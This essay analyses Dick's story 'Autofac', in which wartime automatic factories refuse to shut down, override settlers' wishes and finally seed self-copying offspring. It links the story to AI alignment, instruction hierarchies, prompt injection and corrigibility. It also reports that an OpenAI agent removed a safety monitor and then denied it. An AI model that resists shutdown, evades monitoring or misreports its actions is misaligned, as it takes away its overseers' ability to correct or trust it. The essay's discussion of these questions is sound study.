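# Runaway automated production in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" and related fiction

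## What happens in "Autofac" and how Dick came to write it

"Autofac" is a science fiction story of about 9,000 words by the American writer Philip K. Dick, published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. The title is short for "automatic factory". In the story, a worldwide system of these factories, set up to supply people during a war, keeps mining, manufacturing and delivering goods after the war has ended, and the survivors cannot find a way to turn it off.

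Fiction about automation is much older than 1955. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Automation*, much of it records a loss of faith in the utopian hope that machines would free people from labour. Several fears replaced that hope, including the fear that machines might destroy the world by using up its resources. Dick wrote a number of stories featuring fully automated factories, and *Automation* singles out "Autofac".

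### The story

"Autofac" is set in the United States, five years after the early days of a nuclear war that Dick calls the Total Global Conflict. During the war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics ran a planetwide network of automated factories called autofacs. Each autofac has its own territory, where it digs ore, makes goods and sends them to the settlements in trucks without a driver's cabin. The Institute disappeared in the war, along with its knowledge of how to command the factories.

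Three men wait by a road near the Kansas City factory, a scarred metal cube that lies mostly underground at the foot of some mountains. O'Neill, a visitor from the Chicago area, knows as much about the autofacs as anyone still alive. The other two are locals: Morrison, who is heavy and quick to anger, and Earl Perine, who is skinny and nervous. They try to make the delivery truck break its routine. After two tricks fail, they submit a written complaint that the milk is "pizzled", a nonsense word, and learn that the factory will send a representative.

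The factory representative, a talking machine on a roughly human frame, meets them in a living room. O'Neill eventually asks it to shut the network down. It replies that the network will stop only when its output duplicates what others produce, and nobody else is producing anything. Morrison smashes the machine with a steel pipe. A repair team carries off the pieces, an identical representative arrives, and its remark about dwindling raw materials gives O'Neill an idea.

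The settlements study their back orders and find that the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten. They strip all the tungsten they can from tools, switches and surgical equipment and pile it at a spot equally far from both factories. The two factories' machines fight over the pile, other factories join in, and the network suspends deliveries.

Thirteen months later the settlers are farming ragged fields with handmade tools. O'Neill, Judith and Perine watch a flying bomb from San Francisco follow a crippled ore cart into the Kansas City factory and blow the factory up. O'Neill and Morrison climb down through the wreck, hoping to salvage machinery, and feel the floor humming. They cut through it with a blowtorch and glimpse a sealed assembly line at work before a mobile unit welds the hole shut. The product travels up a tube to a nozzle hidden among vines, which is shooting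 pellets into the sky in a "torrent of metal seeds". One pellet has hit the mountainside and split, exposing microscopic machines. At another pellet nearby, the machines have built enough for O'Neill to recognise a miniature copy of the factory. Morrison guesses that the pellets are landing all over the Earth, and O'Neill wonders whether some of them can leave it.

(Anyone who looks the story up online may be puzzled by the names. Fandom's *Autofac (short story)*, a scanned copy, has "Ferine" for Perine until late in the text.)

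Nobody in the story shows that the factories make bad goods. The truck in the first scene brings a microscope, a radio, medical supplies and plenty of food. O'Neill wants control of industry because he thinks people can't rebuild the country with their bare hands, and Morrison worries about the mining, which has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. Dick shows life without the factories well before the settlers have to live it. From a helicopter, O'Neill and Morrison see a colony of gaunt people living in the ruins of their old town, too far from any autofac to get supplies, with a few acres of wilting vegetables and a sick horse. So the settlers have a case, but they are risking a lot. After the Kansas City factory blows up, O'Neill announces that they have destroyed the network, then asks whether that was what they wanted.

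### Cybernetics and the automatic factory

Cybernetics, the field in the Institute's name, is the study of how machines, animals and organisations control what they do through feedback, using information about the results of their actions to adjust what they do next. A thermostat, the standard small example, measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener took the word from the Greek for "steersman" and made it famous with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Dick's factories work the same way. They sample their territory to find out what people lack, send a truck, register what happens to the load, and send more if something has gone wrong with it.

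By about 1950 businessmen were listening to Wiener. Time's *Come the Revolution* covered a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where Wiener, the guest of honour, warned that automatic factories might arrive faster than society could provide for the workers they displaced. He thought a third world war would make this very likely. The armed services would take the men, and the machines that replaced them would stay after the war because they were cheaper and more efficient. Another speaker, Luther Gulick of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that about 7.5 million workers would lose their jobs within ten years. A Remington Rand executive was confident that his company's UNIVAC computer was no Frankenstein's monster, though it could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes.

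Dick's premise is close to Wiener's: machines brought in during a war remain after it ends. The similarity does not prove that Dick had read about the dinner, and the harm in the story is different. Wiener feared mass unemployment, but Dick's settlers do not worry about jobs or wages. While the trucks keep coming, they have food, clothes and neat plastic houses. They can even place orders, but they have no way to take over the equipment or stop it.

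The idea was in the general press too. *Fortune* ran a cover story called "Machines without Men" in 1946, and Rough Type's *Dawn of the automatic age* connects the enthusiasm of those years with labour unrest, at a time when strikes were frequent and military and industrial planners saw automation as a way to shift power from workers to managers. In 1954, the year Dick finished "Autofac", *Popular Mechanics* ran an article called "Is the Automatic Factory Here?", which Afflictor's *Today’s Automatic Machines With Their Electronic Brains Are The Advance Guard* excerpts.

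A 1954 article on automation in the left-wing magazine *Fourth International*, now on the Marxists Internet Archive, described what a fully automatic factory would need. Most of it already existed: machines that fed themselves, devices that inspected the output and corrected the settings, and computers that linked the separate machines into one line. Engineers had not yet developed machines that could repair themselves or add new parts to themselves, though the article treated both as only engineering problems. Dick's factories can do both. A repair team collects the broken representative within minutes, and when O'Neill shorts out the Chicago factory's protective fence to steal its data tapes, the factory puts up a better one. The pellets at the end extend the second ability to building whole new factories. Machines that can build working copies of themselves from the materials around them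 are called self-replicating, and Dick had already written about them, as weapons, in "Second Variety" (1953).

### The manuscript and the quarrel with Gold

Dick's agent, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received the manuscripts of "Autofac" and another story, "Service Call", on October 11, 1954. Dick was writing very fast in these years. He published twenty-seven stories in 1953 and almost as many in 1954, as he told Lupoff (1987) in *A Conversation With Philip K. Dick*, and at one point seven were on the newsstands in the same month. His main market, *Galaxy*, paid three cents a word when most of its rivals had been paying one, so a story the length of "Autofac" would have earned roughly $270.

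Horace L. Gold edited the magazine, which he had started in 1950 and quickly made one of the leading magazines in the field. He had agoraphobia after serving in the Second World War and did much of the job by telephone from his apartment. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Gold, H L*, he gave contributors ideas that they turned into famous stories, and he had a reputation for overediting. William Tenn, another *Galaxy* writer, complained of finding a paragraph of Gold's private musing in the middle of a story Tenn had written.

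Dick made the same complaint more strongly. He told Lupoff that Gold would add whole new scenes and characters without telling the author, who would find out on publication that he had "collaborated with Horace Gold". Dick told Gold that he would send nothing more unless this stopped. Elsewhere he wrote that after this ultimatum Gold "bought nothing from me at all". "Autofac" seems to have been the story that led to the break.

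Dick's memory of the dates is not quite reliable. In the interview he placed the fight in 1954, but "Autofac" did not reach his agent until October of that year and was published thirteen months later, and the agent's letter confirming the break is dated January 17, 1956. Either Dick was off by a year or so, or he had begun arguing with Gold over earlier stories. He also said he stayed away from *Galaxy* until it had a new editor, but he sold the magazine "War Game" in 1959, and Gold did not retire until 1961. The writer Frederik Pohl was already doing some of Gold's work, which may explain the discrepancy. Dick's statements are consistent with each other and with the letter on the main point, that he fell out with Gold over altered text and lost his best customer.

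It is harder to tell what Gold changed in "Autofac", because Dick complained about Gold's habits in general and did not list the cuts and additions in this story. If Gold was capable of writing in a new scene, he could also have written a phrase in the printed text, or conceivably a whole exchange, and only a comparison with the manuscript could show which words are his. An argument that depends on the exact words of the factory representative is therefore about the story as *Galaxy* printed it, and is weaker evidence of what Dick himself thought. The outline of the plot is more certainly Dick's, because he later explained what he had meant by the story, and his explanation fits the ending.

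### Disch's reading and Dick's

"Autofac" was later reprinted in anthologies. The one that most influenced how people read it was probably *The Ruins of Earth* (1971), a collection about environmental catastrophe edited by the science fiction writer Thomas M. Disch. Heller (2011), in *Chunks of dead trees*, notes how closely the book paralleled the ecological movement of the time. Disch titled his introduction "On saving the world", according to Open Library. The contents list on Goodreads has "Autofac" in the second part, "Why It Is The Way It Is", next to Harry Harrison's "Roommates". Stories about worse to come went into the third part, "How It Could Get Worse". So Disch was presenting a story about unstoppable factories as an explanation of the present rather than a prediction.

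In a 1976 note on "Autofac", Dick said that Disch had described the story as one of the earliest ecology warnings in science fiction. Dick wrote that his own idea had been that fully automated factories might begin to show "the instinct for survival which organic living entities have", and might perhaps arrive at similar solutions.

The story supports both Disch's reading and Dick's account. The missing minerals and the representative's warning that raw materials are dangerously low fit Disch's reading. But hydrogen bombs caused the slag, the craters and the mutated rats that fill the landscape, and the factories' part in the ruin is depletion, which the characters mostly talk about and the reader hardly sees. Dick's account explains more of the prose. The search machines signal to one another "like bees". Judith, watching the bomb stalk the ore cart, cries out that it is like wild animals.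 The factory's concrete splits like a dried pod, a few pages before the seeds turn up. Gold may have added some of these touches, but the whole ending depends on the seeds, which are a plant's way of dealing with death.

"Instinct" is a loose word for what drives the factories, though, and later writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use more exact terms. An optimizer is a system that selects its actions by how well they serve a fixed objective, whether or not anyone still wants the result. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, a factory that has to deliver milk needs materials, working machinery and its own continued existence, even if nobody gave it a wish to live. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue.

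These terms let us ask where the factories' drive to survive comes from, which Dick's note does not address. It could be an instrumental goal, a by-product of the order to keep people supplied. Or the Institute could have designed it in, because it was building for a nuclear war and expected direct hits. O'Neill leans toward design when he feels the floor humming and calls the buried line an autonomous activity, "set to continue after the rest is gone". Dick does not settle the question. The story is clearer on alignment. The factories start out doing what people want, because their objective suits a country at war, but that objective stays the same when the war ends and people change their minds.

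## How the factories receive human messages

At the start of "Autofac", O'Neill tells the other two men that their problem "is one of communication". Morrison agrees that the truck comes, leaves its load and goes on without any contact. Perine calls the truck dead, blind and deaf. O'Neill disagrees because it is plainly in contact with the outside world in some way. He reasons that certain signals must mean something to it, "maybe half a dozen out of a billion possibilities", and that the settlers have to rediscover them.

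Taken literally, those odds rule out guessing. Someone who tried signals at random, never repeating one, would need about 140 million tries on average to hit one of the six, or roughly 130,000 years at three tries a day. O'Neill is surely not being exact, but the odds explain why he carries a clipboard and insists on writing down what fails. He also chooses his signals deliberately, disrupting a delivery in a particular way each time to find out which disruptions the factory has a procedure for.

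### The truck tests

The truck has a spongelike mass of receptors in place of headlights and a grill, and an antenna for contacting the factory. It tips its cartons onto the road along with an inventory sheet. In the first test, the men tear the cartons open and smash everything inside. The truck, which has already begun to leave, stops, backs up, turns its receptors toward the wreckage and raises the antenna. It then drops an identical load with a duplicate inventory sheet.

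Next they try to return the goods by lifting every carton back onto the truck. O'Neill hopes that undoing the delivery will "drive it crazy". The truck buzzes, starts to leave, then swings round and dumps the load again. The men reload as fast as they can while the truck's grapples push the cartons off the far side.

The truck registers what the men do to the cartons and responds both times, so Perine is wrong about blindness. The settlers mean to refuse the goods, but the factory registers only a failed delivery. Because smashed or returned goods leave the settlement's need unmet, it responds by sending more. A thermostat has the same limitation. If someone opens a window to protest against the heating, the thermostat measures a colder room and runs the heating for longer.

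In the last test, which the men have rehearsed although Perine thinks it is a kid's game, they complain about the product. O'Neill opens a ten-gallon tank of milk and all three drink, letting it run down their chins to make it obvious. O'Neill spits his out and throws away the cup. The others copy him, kick the tank over and shout that the milk is no good. When the truck comes back, O'Neill tastes a second tank and declares it just as bad. The truck drops a metal cylinder containing a form headed "STATE NATURE OF DEFECT".

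This is the first time the factory has asked the men for anything in words, but the form leaves them little room to answer. It lists possible defects, each with a box to mark with the punch-stick provided. Morrison reads out ten, from "contaminated" to "soiled". O'Neill tells him to leave them all blank, because the factory is ready to test the milk and will do its own analysis "and then ignore us". The form also has an open space at the bottom for further data, where Morrison writes, at O'Neill's dictation, that the product is thoroughly pizzled. The truck takes the form and the milk tanks. Its last cylinder announces that a factory representative is coming and that the settlers should have complete data on the deficiency ready.

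### Why a nonsense word worked

O'Neill hoped the word might "jam the works", but the factory kept running and followed what looks like a standing procedure for complaints it cannot classify. The Institute's engineers had left a blank space on the form and built a talking machine that could follow up, so they evidently expected some defects that were not on their list.

Every box on the form stands for something the factory can check. If Morrison had marked "sour", the factory would have tested the milk, found that it wasn't sour and closed the matter. "Pizzled" leaves the complaint unexplained even after the milk passes its tests, so the network sends a machine to collect the missing information. This representative explains that the milk has no foreign elements and meets the network's standards, so the settlers must have rejected it "on a basis outside the test area".

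True statements do worse because the network can dispose of them. When O'Neill says later that the settlers don't want any more milk, the representative has an entry on its tapes to set against him. It has no such entry for a word that doesn't exist. (In Fandom's scan, O'Neill at one point says "Fizzled" instead. That is a scanning error, and it would spoil the trick, since an ordinary English word might well have been on the tapes.)

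Perine is delighted: "We contacted it. We got across." They have the factory's attention, but only on the subject of milk. The factory sent its representative because the word had no meaning, and O'Neill now has to give it one to get any further.

### The interview

The representative introduces itself in a pleasant recorded voice, which O'Neill takes to be that of a dead Institute technician. The recording explains that the representative is a data-collecting machine that can take in facts "relevant to its line of inquiry". It says people should not treat the machine as human or draw it into discussions it is not equipped for. The machine has a purpose, but it cannot think conceptually and can only rearrange material it already has. The recording then clicks off, and the machine continues in a flat version of the same voice.

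O'Neill wants to move the talk from milk to the network as a whole. He begins by playing the dissatisfied customer and insisting on "more careful output". The representative replies that "pizzled" is not in its taped vocabulary and asks which elements are present in the milk or absent from it. O'Neill says the word can't be reduced to chemistry. When the representative asks him to define it in other terms, he takes the chance to say that "pizzled" describes a product made when there is no need for it and rejected because people no longer want it.

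It is a clever move, since it puts a statement about the whole system in a space meant for faults in the milk. But the network can check a definition, and it already has data on need. Its analysis shows that the area needs milk-substitute and has no other source, and the original taped instructions describe milk as essential to the human diet. O'Neill says the settlers have decided to go without, at least until they find cows. The representative answers that this contradicts the tapes and that there are no cows. When Morrison asks why they can't take over the machines and make the milk themselves, it heads for the door, saying that supply will continue until the community finds another source.

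O'Neill and Morrison tell the representative what the settlers want and have decided, and each time the representative answers with what the settlers need. A later factory document does tabulate "requested and factory-analyzed needs" together, so a person can get a request for more of something onto the list, but nobody in the story finds a form for requesting less.

Finally O'Neill blocks the door and drops the pretense. He says that the war is over, that the settlers want to run the equipment themselves, and that the network should shut down because nobody needs it any more. The representative pauses, then answers that the "inoperative cycle" cannot begin until someone outside the network is producing something.

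The machine matches "shut down" with its own technical term, states the condition for it and reports that the condition has not been met. It had asked for a definition of "pizzled", a word it did not know, but it asks for none here. Just before the representative came in, O'Neill had told the others that the settlers couldn't pass on the news that the war was over and that they were ready to take control. He has now done so in plain English, and it makes no difference. His initial view that people can't get a message through to the factories therefore fits the scene by the road but not the one in the living room.

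Whether the representative understands the settlers matters less than the orders it follows. A human clerk who grasped every word and felt sorry for the settlers, but stuck to the same orders, would have given O'Neill the same answer in a kinder voice. Morrison, who calls the answer "a semantic game", is still blaming the words rather than the orders. The representative may understand nothing. By its own account it only rearranges stored material, so the words "shut down" may merely have triggered a stored reply, and Dick gives no way to rule this out.

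### Sensing, vocabulary and authority

A message from a settler has to get through three filters before it can change what the factory does.

The most basic requirement for receiving a message is that some machine detects that something has happened. This is easier to meet than Perine supposed, since the delivery truck can detect smashed crates and even a show of disgust. But the people in the ruined town beyond the delivery area cannot meet it at all, because no truck comes to them.

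The next filter is vocabulary, the set of things the factory can represent once it has sensed them. It includes the ten or more boxes on the form and the words on the tapes. The first two tests failed at this filter because the factory could record a failed delivery but not a refusal. "Pizzled" was also outside the vocabulary, but the Institute had provided for such words, and that helped the settlers.

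The last filter is authority, which determines whose messages count as orders. O'Neill's plain request passes the other two filters but fails this one. The network takes commands from the tapes and treats what the settlers say as complaints or requests for goods. An instruction channel is a route by which a message can change what a machine does, rather than just inform it. The settlers have a limited one for ordering goods, but none for deciding whether the factories should run at all. Their messages carry little weight even as information, since the network relies on its own sampling over anything they tell it about themselves.

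The authority filter is an inference, and the dialogue allows another reading. The representative never says that O'Neill lacks the authority to stop the network. Perhaps nobody has that authority and shutdown depends entirely on what the network measures, in which case an Institute technician would have got the same answer. O'Neill, however, says that the Institute "had complete control over the network", and his half a dozen signals only make sense if somebody could once use them. His expertise is some evidence for his view, but he may be wrong.

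If O'Neill is right, though, his signals probably work more like passwords than like sentences. He calls them "semantic", which suggests that the task is to find words the machine understands. That looks doubtful, because the machine understood him well enough in the interview to refuse. A password works because only certain people are supposed to know it, and the people who knew these signals are dead.

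### Ranked instructions in language models

Unlike the autofac, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can follow a request in almost any wording. They learn from enormous amounts of text, so a person who wants one to stop doesn't need a form. This flexibility also makes authority harder to manage, because any text the model reads might contain an instruction, including a web page it reads on someone's behalf. The model needs some way to decide which instructions to follow.

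OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, which gives each instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules come only from the Spec, and nobody in a conversation can override them. Below them are system messages from OpenAI, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and users can override them just by the way they talk. Tool outputs, quoted text, and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

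In the 2025 version, the model is supposed to gather all the instructions that might apply, then discard any that conflict with a higher level, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or appear to be mistakes. It should treat anything without authority as information, unless someone with authority has said otherwise. So if a user wants a summary of a web page that contains a hidden order to do something else, the model should still summarize the page.

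The autofac network has a crude version of this arrangement. The Institute's tapes are at the top, the settlements' orders for goods are somewhere below, and the network treats a complaint about milk as something to analyse, like the contents of a web page. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the division of labour in the new version of the Spec, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. O'Neill would have done much better with a system that followed the Spec, because a user's request for no more milk is well within those limits.

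The updated Model Spec also puts more weight on what people mean. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model should grasp what people want rather than follow their instructions word for word. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this is because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. An order written for a war that has since ended is a fair example.

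Judgment of this kind has its own danger. The representative, for example, overrules O'Neill about milk because, according to its tapes, milk is good for him. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it describes as substituting the model's judgment for the person's. A model may point out that a user could regret a choice, but the choice remains the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) applies the same thinking to the company's largest goal, benefiting humanity, which OpenAI does not want its models to pursue on their own initiative. The Institute seems to have made the opposite choice. When the settlers smash the representative, its replacement tells them that this harms "best human interests".

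The October revision also adds a section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes, the model should stay open to correction, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the section, uses the term "corrigible", meaning that a machine accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

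Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution written by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The October revision has, if anything, widened this difference. It matters for a case like O'Neill's, where an old order conflicts with a new fact. A rule can help only if its writers foresaw the case. Good character might cope with an unforeseen case, but it is harder for an outsider to predict or check.

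All this describes what the companies are aiming for. A language model learns to respect rank in training, and it can fail to do so. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Among the reasons it gives in the March essay are that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Constantin reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Dick's network has the opposite defect, since as far as the interview shows, it perfectly follows instructions that are five years out of date.

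### What a closed channel protects, and whom it shuts out

The Institute had good reason to be strict about who could stop the factories, although Dick never states it. If anyone who could get a representative into a living room during the war could also shut down the network, a single enemy agent or a settlement with a grudge could have starved a continent. The representative does not even check who O'Neill is. A corps of these machines searched the town at random until one happened to come across him.

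His best argument wouldn't persuade a careful guard anyway, because "The war's over with" is true but is also just what an enemy would say. OpenAI addresses the same difficulty in its 2025 Spec, under which lower-level content, even a moral appeal, should not change how the model interprets higher-level principles. Someone trying to trick a model can type the same sentences as someone with real news, so a system that can't check the facts has to accept both or reject both.

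This arrangement disadvantages people who have a rightful claim but no credentials. Under OpenAI's scheme, a later instruction replaces an earlier one only if it comes from the same level or a higher one. By that rule, the Institute's tapes remain in force because they were the last message at their level and nobody who could send another has survived.

A language model whose maker had disappeared would be in a similar position, but the result would probably be much milder. Users could still direct its everyday work, and the rules they could not change are mostly prohibitions. If a prohibition became outdated, the model would refuse to do something harmless, whereas the autofacs keep digging because their outdated command is to produce. Under the 2025 Spec, the model should also default to inaction if two root principles conflict, while the network keeps delivering unless its one condition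 for stopping is met.

The Institute could have made its orders lapse unless somebody renewed them. That would have freed the settlers without a password. It would also have cut off the food supply if a bomb had destroyed the Institute in the first month of the war.

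## Why the factories' stopping rule is never met

Instead of a time limit, the Institute gave the network a stopping rule, a condition under which it ends its own work. In Fandom's scan of the text, the factory representative says the inoperative cycle is "not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production". The network samples continually for outside production but has so far found none.

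The stopping rule is sensible for a network that has to keep people alive through a nuclear war. The factories should shut down once people no longer depend on them, and a good sign of that is somebody else making the same goods. The machines can check for this without having to judge whether the war is over or whether the man talking to them represents anyone else.

Perine sees the problem before the representative states the general rule, because he has just heard the rule applied to milk. The network will keep delivering milk until the community finds another source, but it controls all the existing equipment for making synthetic milk. "How can we find other sources?" Perine shouts. "You have the whole setup!" He adds that the network calls the settlers incapable and never gives them a chance to show otherwise.

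The network measures output, which is zero, and its representative has not called anyone incapable. Perine's complaint is still a good one, because the network is the reason output is zero. Its sampling would give the same result for a town of experienced dairy workers if the network had locked them out of the dairy.

The arrangement resembles what programmers call a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for something the other holds, so neither can proceed. The settlers need the machines to produce goods, but the network will keep using the machines until the settlers produce. Morrison calls this a paradox, which is not quite right, since a community that found a large herd of cows could meet the condition for milk without any contradiction.

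### A small model

The network stops when people outside it make at least as much of a product each day as it does.

Suppose a community needs 100 units of milk a day, so n is 100. Ten machines can each make 10 units a day, but the network holds all ten. People have no machines, so h is 10 × 0, or 0. Because h is less than n, the trucks keep coming, and the next day's sample gives the same result. Nothing in the system changes h, so the network could go on checking indefinitely.

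Stealing a machine wouldn't help the settlers much, because the network also controls the mines and plants that supply the ingredients for synthetic milk.

Perine exaggerates a little. People can make some things with their bare hands, and the squatters in the ruined town keep chickens and grow a few vegetables, so the representative's claim that there is no outside production is literally false. The most likely explanation is that the network samples only the areas it serves, and those people live beyond them. But such small-scale production isn't enough to meet the rule. If the community in the example found a cow or two and got 5 units a day from them, h would be 5 and n would still be 100. The rule can't be met as long as the most that people can make without the machines is less than what the network makes with them.

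The deliveries also keep h low, because a family that gets free food has little reason to grow wheat. Nobody in the settlements tries to grow any until the trucks stop, which is odd, because planting a field where the sampling machines would find it is the obvious way to test the rule. The representative's remark about milk suggests that the network may assess each community and each product separately. If so, a good harvest might have ended flour deliveries to Kansas City while everything else continued. Shutting down the whole network would take far more. On the strictest reading, people somewhere would have to make everything on its trucks, including the microscopes.

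### Releasing one machine at a time

A small change to the rule would end the deadlock. The network could hand over one milk machine with the ingredients to run it, wait until its sampling finds the extra milk, cut its own output by the same amount, and then hand over the next machine.

| Machines handed over | People make (h) | Network makes (n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
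| 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

After ten steps people make all the milk, the network makes none, and nobody has gone short on the way.

In the middle of the table, after five steps, h and n are both 50, so a network still following the original rule would shut down. The community would then get only 50 of the 100 units it needs, at least until people had the other five machines running. The gradual rule therefore has to compare h with the community's need, which stays at 100, because n falls as the network withdraws. Under the original rule this made no difference, since the network supplied the whole need and n was equal to it.

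The gradual rule also gives Perine the chance he wanted, with limited risk. If the settlers wreck the first machine or can't work out how to run it, the sampling detects no new milk and the network keeps the other nine. The community loses a tenth of its supply until the network builds a replacement, which it can easily do. Under the original rule, the network never finds out whether the settlers can run a machine, because it never gives them one.

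The stopping rule would have required the Institute to trust people with the equipment, and O'Neill doubts that the Institute did. When Perine asks whether the network's growth has a limit, O'Neill says that each factory is confined to its own area but the network as a whole has no limit. He says the Institute gave the network top priority, and "we mere people come second".

### Why a wartime designer might want a stubborn rule

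The Institute may have had people's interests in mind, though O'Neill's resentment is understandable. It had to weigh the risk that many people would starve if the network stopped while they still needed it against the risk that it would waste ore and get in their way if it kept running after they could manage alone.

Suppose stopping too soon would do 99 times as much harm as running on needlessly. Stopping then does less expected harm only if p, the chance that people can manage without the factories, is above 99%, because p must be greater than 99 × (1 − p). With bombs cutting the roads and destroying the sampling machines, the network would seldom have enough evidence for that, so a rule that almost never triggers would be about right.

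The harm of running too long grows relative to the harm of shutting down too early, because people cannot rebuild with minerals the network has exhausted. If running too long became a third as harmful as shutting down too early, the network should stop once it is 75% confident that it is no longer needed. It has already exhausted several minerals, yet it still requires the level of certainty that was appropriate in its first week.

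Another wartime advantage of the rule is that an enemy could hardly fake the condition that triggers it. A spy might steal a password or pose as a settler, but to trigger this rule the spy's side would have to supply the population with food, clothing and medicine, and by then a shutdown would do no harm. The alternatives are all easier to trigger, and each has a different flaw.

Nobody could forge a fixed shutdown date, and the factories would need only a clock to follow it. But the Institute would have had to guess how long the war would last. The Kansas City factory shows damage from five years of war. A two-year limit would have cut off supplies during the war, while a twenty-year limit would have left the settlers facing fifteen more years of mining.

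A coded signal from the Institute would have let somebody decide when to stop the factories. If O'Neill is right that such signals existed, they were lost when the technicians died. The Institute could have left copies of the code with the settlements, but an enemy could have stolen any one of them. It could also have split the code so that, for example, any six of ten settlements could reconstruct it. An enemy would then have had to capture six settlements, but if the war destroyed five, the remaining five could never stop the network.

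A vote of the settlements seems the fairest way to decide when the factories should stop, and the settlements could have organised one, since they pool their back orders by radio. But the network would need a way to identify eligible voters, and a settlement under enemy occupation would vote as it was told. People in the ruined town would never get a ballot. A majority that could feed itself might also shut down a factory that its neighbours could not live without.

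The settlers might vote to keep the factories running. Steven Owen Godersky, in a summary of the story on Philip K. Dick Fans, calls the automatic supply "a kind of utopia", and many settlers in their plastic houses might have agreed. All of these rules also assume that the network would obey the signal to stop. Research on corrigible machines and the "off-switch game" examines whether a machine would do so.

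How strict a stopping rule needs to be depends on how much damage a false trigger would do. Shutting down a continent's food supply all at once calls for near certainty. Handing over one machine in ten requires less, so a simple vote might be enough to start it, because the next sample would show whether the voters had been right. The Institute set a single standard for shutting everything down at once, when it could have set a low one for releasing the first machine and a very high one for closing the last factory.

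### After thirteen months without deliveries

By the last part of the story, h is no longer zero. The settlers grow wheat, trade with one another, wear coarse clothing they made themselves, and have converted a few trucks to burn wood.

Meanwhile n has collapsed, as the network no longer supplies any wheat, clothing or milk. Read literally, the stopping rule is now met for everything the settlers make, since any amount is more than nothing. Yet the sealed line under the Kansas City factory still produces its pellets.

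Dick doesn't explain this. News of the wheat may not have reached the network, since its factory representatives went off to fight and now lie wrecked around the factory with the trucks and ore carts. Or the rule may apply only to goods for people, and a different order may cover the copying of factories. If the network applies the rule product by product, the rule could also remain unmet because no settlement makes microscopes.

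The sealed chamber is probably the best-supported explanation. O'Neill says the factories had been dividing into autonomous sections to preserve their repair units. A section that can run without the rest of the factory is hard to destroy, and it may also be out of reach of the sampling reports, including any that would stop it. If Dick's 1976 remark about an instinct for survival is the real explanation, the stopping rule is irrelevant, because a factory that copies itself to survive has no reason to check whether anyone else is growing wheat.

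The new factories' behavior depends on whether the pellets carry the old tapes. If they do, a factory growing near Kansas City will sample its surroundings and find more outside production than its predecessor did. It might leave the wheat alone and make only what is missing, something like the gradual handover in reverse. Or it might claim the ore and put the settlers back where they started. O'Neill says of the miniature factory, "For better or worse", then admits that he doesn't know.

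### A real automated factory that closed

In *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, from Robotics Through Science Fiction, the roboticist Robin Murphy compares the autofacs with General Motors' Vanguard plant in Saginaw, Michigan. Roger Smith, then GM's chief executive, spent heavily on robots, hoping for a highly productive factory with few labour problems. According to Murphy, Vanguard opened in 1982, won awards and "ran beautifully", then closed in 1992 because of excess capacity, as it was making parts for cars that people weren't buying.

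Vanguard can't have been a finished factory of the future in 1982. Kochan (1988), in *'Learning laboratory' aims to perfect automation concepts*, found a $52 million investment in making front-wheel-drive axles still under way there in the spring of 1988. The machining area was fully operational, but the assembly area had barely reached commissioning, and GM had not yet built the automated kitting, which Kochan expected to be the most interesting part. If the plant closed in 1992, it was complete for at most about four years. University of Texas' *GM's Plants* describes it as a small demonstration plant for testing new technology, with 42 workers over two shifts, so it was never quite a factory without people.

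The evidence for the closure and its cause is Murphy's account. The timing is plausible. In December 1991 the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that GM had lost a net $2.2 billion worldwide so far that year and expected to lose another $400 million in the final quarter.

Murphy also thinks that Dick's factories contradict themselves, since they are clever enough to withstand attack but too stupid to notice that supply exceeds demand. Murphy is right that they can withstand attack, as the improved fence in Chicago shows. But overproduction is more Vanguard's problem than the autofacs'. The settlers have back orders that the factories haven't filled, most of each load is food, and the settlement falls apart when deliveries stop, so the network is right that people need what it makes. The factories also don't have to be stupid to keep going, because improving their fences doesn't change the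 stopping rule the Institute wrote.

A stopping rule based on sales would not have helped the settlers, who do not pay for the goods. They did not own the factories the way GM owned its axle plant at Saginaw. Nobody had to satisfy a stopping rule in the machines there. Managers outside the plant looked at the market and could close the plant even if it ran perfectly.

They had been using that power on automation for years. A 1986 Christian Science Monitor article, *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*, lists projects that GM had delayed, shrunk or cancelled. Saturn, its new small-car company, would start at 200,000 cars a year instead of 500,000. For another family of cars, GM had planned to move the bodies between work stations on robot carriers, but it went back to an ordinary assembly line because the computers and carriers still had too many bugs. GM had also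 announced that it would close 11 factories, and it sped up the closures because it lost $338.5 million on domestic new cars in one quarter.

Workers had much less say. In the 1991 report, a union official at GM's Oklahoma City assembly plant, where the local represented 5,000 people, said everybody was on edge. Towns with vulnerable plants faced weeks or months of waiting to hear what would happen to them, though they at least knew which company would decide.

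## How supplying people turns into mining, war and self-copying

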